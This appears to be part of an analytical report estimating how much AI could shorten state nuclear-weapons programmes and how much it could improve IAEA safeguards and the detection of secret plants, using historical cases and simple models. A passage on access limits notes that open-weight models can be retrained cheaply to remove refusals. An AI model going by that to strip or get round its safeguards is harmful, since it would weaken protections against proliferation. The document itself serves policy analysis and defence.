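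Some of these cases support the argument better than others. The Soviet Union had to build reactors and processing plants from nothing, so its four years may reflect construction time more than a lack of skill. Livermore's designers were attempting unfamiliar designs, which might have failed even with experienced designers. Pakistan is better evidence, if press reports are right that in 1982 China gave it both a bomb design and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons. Dennis finds that the gift had little effect on the programme's speed, and Jo and Gartzke date Pakistan's first weapon to 1987, five years after the reported gift.

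Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a programme without stopping it. Early failures cost money and cause delays, which gives other governments a chance to act. He also describes how the need for such skill can disappear. When biologists first used the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, each laboratory depended on one technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the skill into a machine, and now almost any laboratory can run the reaction. Much of the practical knowledge that a 1940s programme had to discover was likewise built into ordinary machine tools and electronics, long before language models existed.

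### What stopped Libya and Iraq

Few other programmes had as much outside help as Libya's. From the late 1990s Libya bought centrifuges and parts from the network of A. Q. Khan, the head of Pakistan's enrichment work. The network also gave it weapon drawings, but Libya told the IAEA that it had nobody competent to evaluate them. When Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in December 2003, it had produced no weapon material, and much of the equipment was still in storage.

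Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) traces the failure to the Libyan state. Gaddafi had weakened his own ministries and kept reorganising them, and the country had few scientists and engineers, so no institution could plan and sustain a project of that size. Dennis notes that Gaddafi had often bought advanced foreign weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate, and that a bomb factory delivered in crates would have needed far rarer skills.

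Iraq came closer, with capable scientists, ample money and a leader who wanted results. After Israel bombed its Osirak reactor in 1981, Iraq started a secret enrichment programme. Braut-Hegghammer describes years of drift in the 1980s, when the leadership supervised the scientists poorly and the scientists had reasons to hide bad news. Work went faster after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law took charge in the late 1980s. By the 1991 Gulf War the programme had still not enriched enough uranium for a weapon, partly because it relied heavily on calutrons, the electromagnetic separators that the United States had used in the Second World War. Dennis judges that calutrons might eventually have given Iraq a bomb but never a large arsenal.

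By Jacques Hymans's count in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), states that started dedicated weapons projects before 1970 took roughly seven years to succeed, while the few later projects that succeeded took about seventeen, even though the technology had become easier to get. Hymans attributes most of the slowdown to mismanagement by rulers who interfered in the work, promoted loyal people over able ones and set unrealistic deadlines, which drove good scientists to leave or to stop reporting problems. Later programmes also faced export controls, inspections and sometimes bombing, which could also explain the slowdown. But even if management accounts for only half of the ten-year gap, its effect is larger than most plausible time savings from AI.

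R. Scott Kemp's *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) also suggests that knowledge is not the main barrier. It finds that many states developed simple gas centrifuges without foreign designs, using small teams and fairly ordinary workshops. It concludes that controls on technology restrain proliferation less than governments tend to think, and that restraint depends more on what states want. If Kemp is right, AI helps a competent state less than the difficulty of the subject suggests, because such a state could already work out the basic machine. Learning to run thousands of centrifuges reliably takes longer, and AI's help with diagnosing faults might matter more at that stage.

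| Programme | What it already had | What still held it back |
|---|---|---|
| Nth Country Experiment | Able physicists, open literature, computers | It stopped at a paper design |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | Plans of an American bomb | Building a nuclear industry |
| Pakistan after 1982 | Reportedly, a design and material for two bombs | Learning to make the design work |
| Iraq, 1981–91 | Money and trained scientists | Slow enrichment methods, poor supervision |
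| Libya to 2003 | Centrifuge parts and weapon drawings | Few specialists, weak institutions |

### Could AI stand in for the missing experts?

Allison and Herzog argue that language models may guide less experienced staff through work that once required specialists, and that in the worst case the best systems could rival entire weapon design teams within a few years. They cite several earlier works, including Kaplow and Musto's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Nuclear Weapons* (2025), for the claim that machine expertise may soon replace scarce skilled people.

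Allison and Herzog's argument about incentives is stronger than their worst case. Companies compete to make general models better at mathematics, coding and engineering, and a state can use those abilities for weapons work even though no company would build a model for that purpose. Allison and Herzog add that a state may be more likely to try to build the bomb once it sees it as feasible, which would raise A as well as s_u.

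The political scientist Alexander Montgomery, whose argument Allison and Herzog summarise, expects AI to speed up a weapons programme less. He argues that states have struggled to absorb new technology into nuclear programmes because it was complicated, it required tacit knowledge and their institutions were weak, and that AI would meet the same obstacles. Allison and Herzog reply that earlier cases involved specialised hardware, whereas people everywhere already use commercial AI, so a state would have trained users from the start. They compare this to Ukraine, where drone-racing hobbyists became the core of the country's military drone operations.

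The analogy is only partly convincing, because a drone pilot can crash a cheap machine and fly a better one the same day, while a secret weapons programme gets slow, expensive feedback and can't recruit openly. But Montgomery's historical cases are also an imperfect comparison. Libya received centrifuge parts, whereas an AI model can answer an engineer's questions, read test results and suggest what went wrong, much as a visiting consultant would.

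How far AI speeds a weapons programme depends largely on which skills the programme lacks. Models learn mostly from public text, and the experience of people who have built nuclear weapons is largely secret or was never written down. Dennis points out that a beginner also needs explicit and tacit knowledge in many ordinary fields, such as metallurgy and electronics. The public record on these fields is enormous. AI should therefore help most with the routine engineering that takes up most of a programme's time, and least with the few judgements specific to nuclear weapons. It would also do less to solve the problems caused by a ruler who punishes people for reporting bad news.

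### A ten-year programme

Suppose a programme takes ten years, of which w years go to design and troubleshooting and the rest to building plants and producing material. If AI makes the first kind of work k times as fast and leaves the rest unchanged, the programme takes

(10 − w) + w/k years.

With k = 3, the programme saves two years if w = 3 (three years shrink to one) and four years if w = 6 (six years shrink to two).

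| Speed of design and troubleshooting | Programme length if they take 3 of the 10 years | Programme length if they take 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times as fast | 9.5 years | 9 years |
| 3 times | 8 years | 6 years |
| 10 times | 7.3 years | 4.6 years |
| Instant | 7 years | 4 years |

Montgomery's position corresponds roughly to the top row, where a weak organisation gains little from the tool, however much of the work the tool could speed up. Allison and Herzog's worst case is towards the bottom right. They still cap the gain in their simulation, reasoning that material and throughput would constrain even a programme with superintelligent design aids. The bottom row shows this limit, since making design instant saves at most three years if design would otherwise take three years.

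The example also assumes that the tasks are done one after another. If a team designs the weapon while others build the enrichment plant, and the plant takes longer, faster design saves no time. The Nth Country physicists would have finished years before most countries could have produced the plutonium. So w should include only the work that everything else has to wait for, such as finding out why a plant is not producing. That probably makes w smaller than three for the weapon's design and larger for the plants.

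An estimator can convert time saved into a higher chance of success. If a programme has a 10 per cent chance of ending in any given year, whether through discovery, a coup or a change of mind, its chance of surviving ten years is 0.9^10, or about 35 per cent. That is close to the four in eleven used for the central baseline. The chance rises to 43 per cent for an eight-year programme and 53 per cent for a six-year one. These figures cover detected and undetected attempts together, so anyone who uses them should not also raise s_u and s_d for speed. The figures would be too high if outsiders usually discover programmes when a large plant appears, because a programme needs the plant however fast the design work goes.

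### What AI developers test, and what they keep secret

No developer has published a value for k. Developers test models for nuclear and radiological risk before release (radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion), but the tests mostly measure whether a model can answer questions. Governments keep the most relevant results secret.

According to the safety document, or system card, that Anthropic published with its Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 models in May 2025, the company leaves nuclear evaluations to the US National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which is responsible for the American stockpile. The NNSA gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, and Anthropic does not publish the results. The secrecy is reasonable, because a list of the questions that a model answers well would be useful to a weapons programme. But it means that outsiders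 cannot tell whether government testers found a large uplift or none.

Anthropic's safety policy at the time did define a threshold for states, which a model would cross by substantially helping a moderately resourced state programme that already had expert teams. That is close to what an estimator wants to measure. However, the tests Anthropic published for chemical, biological and nuclear capabilities were mainly biological, so they provide little evidence of how near a model was to the threshold in nuclear work.

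OpenAI's system cards of late 2024 and early 2025 included some results from testing its models on unclassified questions about nuclear and radiological subjects. The company warned that American law on nuclear secrets limited what it could ask, and that a full assessment would need classified details. A high score shows that a model can answer questions from the open literature. The Nth Country physicists knew that literature too, and they could not check their answers against the classified calculations.

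In April 2025 OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological capabilities to a list of research categories in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that sets out which dangerous capabilities it must measure and guard against. The framework had originally tracked them together with chemical and biological capabilities, which stayed in the tracked categories. The research list is for capabilities that could cause severe harm but do not yet meet the criteria for tracking, which include being plausible, measurable and new compared with existing tools. The move suggests that OpenAI saw less immediate danger from nuclear uplift than from biological uplift. It is not evidence that the uplift to a state is zero, because the criteria also depend on whether anyone can measure it.

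The best-documented safeguard is a classifier that Anthropic built with the NNSA and described in August 2025. The program sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. The hard part was separating weapons questions from the many legitimate ones about reactors, medicine and history. In a test on artificially generated prompts, it caught 94.8 per cent of the harmful ones and flagged none of the harmless ones. Anthropic reported an overall accuracy of about 96 per cent.

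A classifier that raises no false alarms on a small test may still raise many in use. If 100 of the test prompts were harmless, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3 per cent. After deploying the classifier, Anthropic found false alarms when news from the Middle East led people to ask innocent questions about nuclear weapons, and it used a second review to identify them. A detection rate near 95 per cent is good for catching a single persistent user, but it does not measure how much a model could help a programme that never sends Anthropic a question.

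### The nearest controlled trial

The closest thing to a measurement of how much AI helps with hands-on work comes from biology. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (February 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either language models and the internet or the internet alone while attempting a series of standard virology tasks in a real laboratory. In the AI group, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, which was the main outcome, compared with 6.6 per cent of the other group. The difference was not statistically significant.

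Those percentages amount to four people in one group and five in the other, so the trial could not have detected a moderate effect on the main outcome. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. Pooling the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The result is consistent with a useful gain, no gain or a modest loss, but it is evidence against the idea that mid-2025 models could turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks.

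AI could speed a state programme by more or less than that trial suggests. A state's physicists and engineers can recognise a wrong answer, so they may get more from a model than beginners do, but they also know more already, so a model has less to teach them. They work in teams for years and can assign someone to learn to use the tool well. Their hardest problems involve industrial plants, which are unlike a laboratory bench. A programme that started today would also use much stronger models than those of mid-2025. The trial therefore supports caution about claims that AI has already removed the tacit-knowledge barrier, but it cannot provide a value for k.

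A more useful experiment would measure how long experienced engineers take, with and without AI, to get an unfamiliar industrial process running. The process could be unrelated to weapons but use equipment that must be about as precise and reliable as a weapons programme's. The experiment would not capture the effects of secrecy or political interference, but it would measure time, which no published nuclear evaluation does.

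### Access limits against a government

A developer that runs a model on its own computers can refuse questions, watch for suspicious patterns and close accounts. These measures work best against individuals and small groups. A government with a secret weapons programme has little reason to submit its questions to an American company's service, since the company might pass them to the authorities.

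A state that does not want a developer to see its questions can use an open-weight model. The developer of such a model publishes its weights, which are the numbers it learned in training, and anyone with enough computing power can then run it privately. The developer cannot withdraw the model, and users can retrain it to remove refusals, usually at a small fraction of the original training cost. A state can also add its own technical documents, so leaving sensitive material out of the training data gives less protection.

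Allison and Herzog want export controls to cover open-weight models that a state could adapt for proliferation. An American rule issued in January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most advanced closed models, but it exempted published weights. In May 2025 the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule. Controls on future releases could keep stronger models out of a programme's reach, but models already published would remain available.

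The likely benefit of access limits against a state is therefore delay. With a threefold speed-up, the programme with six years of design and troubleshooting would finish that work in two. If limits denied it a capable model for the first year, it would do one year's work at the old speed and the remaining five years' work in 1.67 years, for a total of 2.67 years. A one-year delay in access would thus delay the programme by eight months. If open models caught up within a few months, the delay would be shorter still. If developers kept the most capable systems closed for a decade and guarded the weights against theft, the delay could be most of the four years that AI would otherwise save.

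Computing power may limit a programme more than refusals do. A state can run a capable open model for a team of engineers on a modest number of chips, but running thousands of copies to do most of the research would take far more. Controls on chips would then limit how much work the AI could do, even if they did not limit the information it could provide.

### How many years to assume

AI would probably speed up some states' weapons programmes much more than others'. Japan and South Korea already have the specialists, and a political decision would matter more to them than faster engineering. Iran has long experience with centrifuges, but Israel killed more than a dozen of its nuclear scientists in June 2025, and AI might help their successors recover some of the lost expertise. A rich state with good universities and little nuclear experience could gain the most, because its scientists and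 engineers could use AI's advice and would still have much to learn. A state organised like Gaddafi's Libya would gain little until it could keep a project staffed and supervised.

For an average attempt, a reasonable central assumption is that 4.5 of the ten years go to work that AI can speed up and that holds up other tasks, and that AI doubles the pace of this work. The programme then takes 7.75 years. If it has a 10 per cent chance of ending each year, its chance of success rises from 35 to about 44 per cent. A low estimate, with three years of such work done 1.2 times as fast, gives 37 per cent, and a high estimate, with six years done three times as fast, gives 53 per cent.

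The doubling is a judgement that no experiment directly supports. It is higher than the evidence from mid-2025 models would justify because a programme that began in 2027 would still be running in the mid-2030s and would switch to better models as they appeared. The size of its reactors or enrichment plants would still limit how fast it could produce fissile material.

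## Estimating what AI adds to international inspections

A faster weapons programme gives inspectors less time to detect it, but inspectors can use AI too. The IAEA already uses it to sort documents and review camera footage. This should raise d, the chance of timely detection, where inspectors have more evidence than they can examine. AI helps much less where a government withholds evidence, as Iran has done at most of its plants since June 2025. The estimates below cover declared facilities.

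### A year of inspections

The workload figures in this table come from a video the IAEA showed in November 2026, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).

| Part of the work | Amount in 2025 | Where AI stands |
|---|---|---|
| Field verification, including material accounts | Nearly 3,000 verifications | Mostly proposed |
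| Cameras | Nearly 1,400 | In use at European inspectorates; the IAEA has tested its own system |
| Seals | More than 24,000 checked | In development |
| Samples | Nearly 1,000 collected | Little planned |
| Evaluation of each state | More than 2,800 satellite images acquired | In use for sorting documents; prototypes for deeper analysis |

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at more than 1,400 facilities and other locations. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, gave these figures to the UN Security Council in October 2026, according to News' *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant IAEA access* (2026). That averages about ten days a year per location, but the agency visits sensitive plants far more often.

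The IAEA's safeguards department describes "a growing workload and strained budgets" in *Enhancing Capabilities for Nuclear Verification* (2026), but gives no totals for spending or staff. The agency acquired 556 satellite images in 2017 and 1,768 in 2023, according to *AI for Nuclear Safeguards Verification* (Parada, Martindale and colleagues, 2024), a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States. It acquired almost 60 per cent more images in 2025 than in 2023.

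According to the same document, the regular budget covers inspections, while new capabilities depend increasingly on voluntary contributions from governments and other partners. Advanced analysis tools, including AI, and training staff to use them are among the 17 capabilities for which the department most needs outside support. A tool that works well in a trial may therefore go unfunded for years.

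### Material accounts

Safeguards begin with accounting, in which a plant's operator reports how much nuclear material it had at the start of a period, what came in, what went out and what remains. Inspectors then count and measure a random selection of items to check whether the report is accurate.

Counting works well at most reactors, where the fuel comes in solid assemblies with serial numbers. At plants that process material as a liquid, powder or gas, inspectors have to measure it, and every measurement has some error. Suppose a plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and the combined error is 0.5 per cent. Then 40 kg, or five significant quantities, could be missing without showing up in the accounts. Software can search thousands of readings for a slow drift that a person would overlook, but it can't make the instruments more precise.

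Most uses of AI at this step are still proposals. The IAEA wants highly automated processing of instrument data and better tools for choosing which items to inspect. It also wants to detect the production of highly enriched uranium in real time at plants declared to make only low-enriched uranium. Real-time detection could raise d considerably, because a state needs only days or weeks to turn the material into weapon components. But the agency classes this as an instrument problem, so AI could interpret the readings only after someone builds a suitable sensor.

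### Cameras and seals

Between inspectors' visits, cameras record places such as the ponds where reactor operators store spent fuel. Inspectors later compare the images with what the operator reported. Almost all the footage shows nothing of interest, which makes the work slow and tiring.

The best-documented AI system for this job comes from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. *Interactive Training of Machine Learning Models for Nuclear Safeguards Surveillance* (Casado-Coscolla, Sanchez-Belenguer et al., 2026), written with IAEA staff, describes a tool that lets inspectors train their own models. Plants differ so much that no ready-made model recognises the relevant objects in all of them, so the tool trains a separate model for each camera and area of interest. A general vision model turns each image into a numerical description, which a small classifier uses to detect whether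 the image shows the activity in question.

Inspectors have little time to label thousands of training images, so the tool uses active learning to pick out the images whose labels would improve the model most, and label propagation to copy an inspector's label to similar images. The researchers tested the tool in a validation campaign at the nuclear inspectorates.

Euratom, the European Union's nuclear inspectorate, is now introducing the tool. In one six-month period it cut the number of events that needed close manual review from 700 to 11, according to the Joint Research Centre's *How does AI strengthen nuclear safeguards?* (2026). The centre says the tool still spots everything that matters, but does not give a miss rate or the number of events in the test.

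For detection, the miss rate matters more than the time saved. If a model misses none of n relevant events in a test, the tester can be 95 per cent confident only that its true miss rate is below about 3/n. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent therefore takes about 300 events with no misses. If all 11 events in the example were relevant, the same cameras would need almost 14 years to produce 300. Testers can pool results from many cameras, but each camera has its own model, so good results from one are weaker evidence about another. Nearly all the events are also ordinary fuel handling, which an operator has no reason to disguise.

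The IAEA has developed a deep learning system for CANDU reactors, a Canadian design whose spent fuel is especially burdensome for reviewers. It looks for casks, the heavy containers used to move spent fuel, on their way from the ponds to dry storage. *Tracking Spent Fuel Movements with a Modular Deep Learning System* (Thomas, Pollack and colleagues, 2024) reports that in tests it was "far superior" to the usual motion-detection software. The system flags events and fills in part of a report, and an inspector decides what the events mean.

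This system could also make detection faster, because it can process images as cameras send them to the agency's servers. If inspectors collected footage every three months, a diversion just after one visit could go unnoticed for almost three months, which is long enough to turn spent fuel into weapon components, according to the IAEA's planning figures. Automatic review of transmitted images could alert inspectors the next day. Detecting a diversion three months sooner matters more for d than saving an inspector a week of work, but it requires a data link that the state allows and keeps running.

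Newer systems let an inspector search footage by typing a description. *FatCat* (Puyleart, Grimes and colleagues, 2026) describes such a toolkit from Pacific Northwest National Laboratory. At a training exercise, it processed the images overnight, and the developers showed participants the results on the last day. The participants liked the prototype's text search, which is encouraging but does not show how much the search would miss.

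*Machine learning at the edge to improve in-field safeguards inspections* (2024) covers two and a half years of work at Sandia National Laboratories, in the United States, on AI that runs on an inspector's own device. The stated aim is to finish field work sooner and spot anomalies. Inspectors use seals to show whether someone has opened a container or piece of equipment since the last visit. Such a device could read the numbers on the seals and match them with a list, which would prevent some clerical errors, but the physical seal would still provide the evidence.

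### Samples and the evaluation of each state

Inspectors take samples of nuclear material to check its composition. They also wipe surfaces for dust, because a few microscopic particles can reveal undeclared enrichment. The IAEA's list of improvements to this work includes laboratory capacity, instruments, reference materials and ways to date uranium and plutonium particles, but not AI. Image recognition might help a laboratory pick out man-made particles, but someone would still have to collect the dust and measure it.

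AI can add more when analysts evaluate a state as a whole, comparing its declarations with inspection results, satellite images, trade records, scientific papers and news. According to Parada and colleagues, the agency's software continuously collects documents from the web for analysts to review and label. The agency has also built prototypes that rank new documents by relevance and sort them by stage of the fuel cycle.

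Language models could help analysts notice when a university's published research does not fit its government's declarations. To reduce invented answers, a developer can make the program retrieve relevant passages from the agency's files before the model answers. This is more useful than a summary without sources because an analyst can check the passages, though the program may still retrieve the wrong passage or misinterpret the right one.

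The agency first has to organise its own data. The latest update of its strategy includes initiatives to bring information from separate systems onto a single secure platform, and to find suitable uses for AI and write the rules for them. As of January 2026, the agency had some useful tools but was still preparing for wider use.

### Why people draw the conclusions

The IAEA brought 30 outside experts to Vienna in January 2025 to discuss AI. The IAEA's summary, *Artificial Intelligence for Nuclear Verification*, says AI helps with reviewing footage and prioritising documents but cannot replace inspectors and analysts or recommend safeguards conclusions. This limit is partly a judgement about the models of early 2025, which have since improved, and partly a rule about who should be responsible for a finding.

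Models for detecting secret weapons work are hard to train and test because there are few known examples. In 2023 Sandia tried to make up for a shortage of images by generating artificial pictures of uranium hexafluoride containers, which hold the gas that centrifuges enrich. It trained models on these pictures and tested them on real ones. Vision models can learn irrelevant features from such training, according to Open Nuclear Network's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Convergence with Nuclear Safety, Security and Safeguards*. A model might, for example, rely on a background that the image generator often produced and so perform badly in a real warehouse.

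Inspectors also have to explain their suspicions. They can ask a government why a cask moved on a day when the operator reported no movement. But if they can say only that a model gave the country a risk score of 0.93, the government can't usefully respond, and the IAEA's board, which represents member states, can't judge whether the score is right.

Confidentiality limits which models the agency can use. Governments give it commercially and militarily sensitive information, which it processes on a network with no outside connection, so it has to run models on its own computers instead of sending files to a company's online service. The workshop therefore favoured small, specialised programs for many tasks. Open-weight models will narrow the gap between the agency's systems and the best ones on sale, but the agency's will probably remain weaker.

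False alarms would be a serious problem even for an accurate model. Grossi told the Security Council that the agency had drawn conclusions for 179 states. Suppose one of them had a hidden weapons programme, and a model had a 90 per cent chance of flagging that state and a 1 per cent chance of flagging each of the others. On average it would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.8 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms would be correct. That is accurate enough to help an analyst decide where to look next, but far too unreliable to support an accusation.

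An accusation can have severe consequences. Military action against Iran has followed IAEA findings twice in eighteen months, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not prove that the findings led to the attacks. Iran accused the agency of helping the attackers, and Grossi "vigorously" rejected the charge, according to Massoud's *UN nuclear chief says inspectors working in Iran* (2025). If such a finding had come from a model that nobody could explain, the agency would have had a much harder time defending itself.

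Parada and colleagues warn that a state could forge satellite images to implicate a rival or hide its own work. Some of the IAEA's investigations of undeclared activity began with information from third parties, so the agency has good reason to keep accepting it, but forged evidence could arrive the same way. AI can help detect forgeries, but analysts would still want an independent image or a site visit.

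### The claims about Palantir

In 2025 some commentators claimed that software from Palantir, an American data-analysis company with military and intelligence customers, had shaped the IAEA's findings on Iran. The workshop summary does not mention the company, which is not evidence either way. Showing that the software had generated the agency's suspicions would require evidence of a particular prediction and of its influence on a particular finding. Evidence that the agency stored and searched its files with the software would not be enough.

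The board's stated reasons are easier to establish. On 12 June 2025 it found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement for failing, since 2019, to cooperate fully over undeclared nuclear material and activities at several undeclared locations. This account comes from a Persian text of an IAEA report in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت*. A dispute that old can be explained without a predictive program, although software could still have helped analysts handle the files. The Palantir claim remains unresolved and gives no reason to raise or lower d.

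### Iran after the inspectors left

The IAEA inspected Iranian facilities almost every day until Israel attacked on 13 June 2025. By the end of the month it had withdrawn all its inspectors for their safety.

Inspectors regained some access that autumn. After Grossi and Iran's foreign minister signed an agreement in Cairo, inspectors visited undamaged sites, including the Bushehr power plant and the Tehran Research Reactor, according to Castanet's *UN watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile*. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November 2025, and a second war began on 28 February 2026. In July, DiCarlo, the UN's head of political affairs, told the Security Council that the agency had reported no field verification under Iran's safeguards agreement (*USG DiCarlo urges constructive engagement towards peaceful resolution of Iran nuclear issue*, 2026). By October inspectors were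 working at Bushehr again, but nowhere else.

In its report of 13 November 2026, the agency said it could no longer verify 440.9 kg of uranium enriched up to 60 per cent and 8,599.6 kg of less enriched uranium. It calls this a loss of "continuity of knowledge". Inspectors can rely on an earlier measurement as long as cameras and seals keep an unbroken record, but after a long gap they have to find the material and measure it again. AI cannot reconstruct the missing record from cameras that were not running.

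The IAEA safeguards about 250,000 significant quantities of nuclear material worldwide, according to Shorouk News' *الوكالة الدولية للطاقة الذرية*. Iran's uranium enriched to 60 per cent makes up about 0.004 per cent of this. An AI system that improved monitoring of only the rest would still miss the stockpile that worries governments most.

The agency has continued to monitor the bombed facilities remotely. In October 2026 Grossi told the Security Council that this monitoring had found no sign of attempts to repair or rebuild them, but that "nothing replaces access to the facilities to verify the actual situation", according to Arab News' *No sign Iran is rebuilding nuclear sites*. Satellites are good at showing new construction above ground but much less useful for finding out whether uranium is still in a tunnel.

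Inspectors were due to visit the enrichment plant at Isfahan on 13 June 2025, the day the bombing began. Weiss (2026) reports in *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile* that satellite images have since shown vehicles moving near the tunnels where diplomats suspect the plant lies. The IAEA still doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material. AI could count the vehicles every day and detect a change in their pattern, but it could not identify their cargo.

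Before the attacks, the agency had reported the size of the stockpile to the nearest tenth of a kilogram. By June 2026, Grossi could offer only a "widespread impression" that the material was still near the Isfahan plant, according to The Times of Israel's *UN agency can’t confirm Iran hasn’t diverted nuclear material from peaceful activity*.

A government that shuts inspectors out gives an immediate but ambiguous warning. Iran says it is refusing access because of American threats to attack its nuclear sites again. A state that wanted to hide a weapons programme might act the same way as one that feared revealing targets to an enemy, so counting every loss of access as a detected attempt would overestimate d.

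In June 2026 Grossi told the agency's board that the conflict had harmed the safeguards system as a whole (IAEA, 2026). If other governments conclude that inspections expose them to attack, they may allow fewer inspections. That loss would occur with or without advanced AI, but it would leave fewer places where AI could help.

### How much to add to d

For an attempt that uses a declared facility, the chance of timely detection through inspections is roughly

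a × c × r

where a is the chance that inspectors keep their access, c is the chance that their measurements, cameras and seals then capture evidence of the attempt, and r is the chance that someone recognises the evidence in time. AI mainly raises r. It may raise c a little by freeing staff for more visits, and it leaves a almost unchanged.

Suppose c and r are both 0.9. With full access, inspectors detect 81 per cent of attempts in time. If AI raises r to 0.95, they detect 85.5 per cent.

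| Access | Without AI | With AI | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept in every attempt | 81% | 85.5% | 4.5 |
| Kept in half of attempts | 40.5% | 42.8% | 2.3 |
| Lost in every attempt | 0% | 0% | 0 |

These inputs are judgements, since no published test measures r. The IAEA still lists better statistical assessment of its detection probability among the capabilities it wants. AI would add more if inspectors had a backlog. If too little staff time had lowered r to 0.75 and AI restored it to 0.9, the gain with full access would be 13.5 percentage points. If inspectors already recognise nearly everything their equipment records, the gain could be less than one point.

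The table counts only inspections on the ground. If inspectors have no access, AI analysis of satellite images might catch an attempt that required visible construction at a known site. After Iran, adding more than a point or two for this would be hard to justify.

A reasonable central estimate is that AI adds about five points at declared facilities where inspectors keep their access, and about one point where they lose it. If inspectors keep access in half of attempts, the average gain is three points. Keeping inspectors in the country in six attempts out of ten instead of five would add about eight points without AI.

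## Estimating the chance of finding a secret plant

A secret plant has no operator's reports, cameras or seals for inspectors to check, and they may not know where it is. Someone has to find it first, usually an intelligence service, a defector or an exile group. AI could help by searching far more images and records than people can. It could also help the state hiding the plant, by shortening the programme and making evidence easier to forge.

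### What a plant gives away

How hard a secret plant is to find depends mostly on what it makes. The US National Academies' *Clandestine Stocks and Production of Nuclear Weapons and Nuclear-Explosive Materials* (2005) compares plants that could each make ten significant quantities of fissile material a year. A reactor with that output gives off about 250 megawatts of heat, as much as a small city, and infrared sensors on satellites can detect it. A centrifuge plant with the same output would need about 10,000 machines, but they would take up roughly 10,000 square metres of floor and use about 300 kilowatts of electricity, as many ordinary industrial buildings do.

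| Plant | Heat or power | What escapes | Appearance from outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor | About 250 MW of heat | Small amounts of radioactive xenon and krypton | Large, with distinctive structures |
| Reprocessing plant | Far less than a reactor | Krypton-85 | Possibly underground, but it needs a reactor's spent fuel |
| Centrifuge plant | About 300 kW of electricity | At most about 1 g of enriched uranium for every 25 kg produced | Much like other industrial buildings |

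Krypton-85, a radioactive gas, escapes when a plant dissolves spent fuel to extract the plutonium. Michael Schoeppner estimated that about 50 air samples, taken at random over an area the size of China, could reveal substantial secret reprocessing before the plant had separated enough plutonium for a first weapon (study summarised by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, IPFM 2018). A small plant would be harder to detect, because decades of civilian and military reprocessing have already put a lot of krypton-85 into the atmosphere. *Present and future potential of krypton-85* (2016) finds that a fixed network of monitoring stations would probably cost too much, and proposes mobile sampling instead. AI could help choose where to sample next and separate a new source from the background, but the air samples would still have to be collected.

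Enrichment plants leave much less detectable evidence than reprocessing plants. A 1999 IAEA study, described by the National Academies, looked at a network of 26 air-sampling stations in the Middle East. The network would probably have detected a small reprocessing plant across the parts of the region most able to support one, but a centrifuge plant over only a tiny fraction of that area. Kemp (2008), in *Initial Analysis of the Detectability of UO2F2 Aerosols Produced by UF6*, therefore suggests looking for the conversion plants that make the centrifuges' feed gas, which may be easier to detect than the centrifuges.

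When that gas leaks, it reacts with moisture in the air and forms a dust that only uranium processing produces. In MIT News' *Explained* (2018), Kemp describes cheap, sealed sensor boxes that would detect the dust across a country. Analysts could then use weather data to trace it back, perhaps to a few buildings. AI would suit the tracing well, but Kemp was still hoping to develop a sensitive enough detector. In *Environmental Detection of Clandestine Nuclear Weapon Programs*, Kemp (2016) had concluded that nobody had deployed a robust detection system. The obstacles were high costs, limited detectors, simple countermeasures and uncertain signal strength, and better software would address only some of them.

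A plant's strongest signal may also come late. A reactor gives off no heat until it starts running, and by then bombing it risks spreading radioactive material. So even perfect thermal monitoring can detect a reactor too late for a state to bomb it without that risk.

### How outsiders found earlier plants

| Site | When work began | When outsiders found it | How |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iraq's enrichment sites | Early 1980s | 1991 | Post-war inspections, a defector and environmental samples |
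| Natanz, Iran | About 2001 | August 2002 | An Iranian opposition group announced it |
| Al-Kibar, Syria | 2001 | 2006–07 | Intelligence work, including photographs from inside |
| Fordow, Iran | Between 2002 and 2006 | Announced September 2009, after years of surveillance | Western intelligence |
| Yongbyon enrichment plant, North Korea | About 2009 | November 2010 | North Korea showed it to visitors |

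The National Academies judge that US intelligence has a good record of detecting nuclear weapons programmes. In every known case up to 2005, they write, it learned of the effort well before the state had a device. This record leaves out programmes that nobody found. Learning that a country has a programme is also easier than finding all its plants. The *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), which the US Air Force commissioned, reported that the American target list for Iraq had two nuclear sites on the eve of the bombing. Inspectors later found more than twenty.

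Better data analysis might have exposed Iraq's secret nuclear work years earlier. Some of the sites were several kilometres across, a Yugoslav company built one of them, and Iraq bought or made parts for thousands of centrifuges. These activities left records in several countries. Software that linked building contracts to equipment orders could have given analysts a reason to look harder, although they would also have had to question their assumption that Iraq's main nuclear work was under inspection.

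The Syrian reactor at al-Kibar is an even stronger case for AI. American officials had their first indication of nuclear cooperation between Syria and North Korea in 1997, and construction began in 2001, but they were not fully convinced about the site until after 2005, according to PBS's *CIA Presents New Evidence of Syria-N. Korea Nuclear Link* (2008). According to a US diplomatic cable published by the New Zealand website Scoop (2008), analysts identified the building as an "enigmatic site" in autumn 2006 and received important new information the following spring. After missing Libya's purchases from the Khan network, Israel reportedly reviewed its existing intelligence and found the reactor. Software that repeatedly checked old files against new images might have flagged the site in 2003 or 2004.

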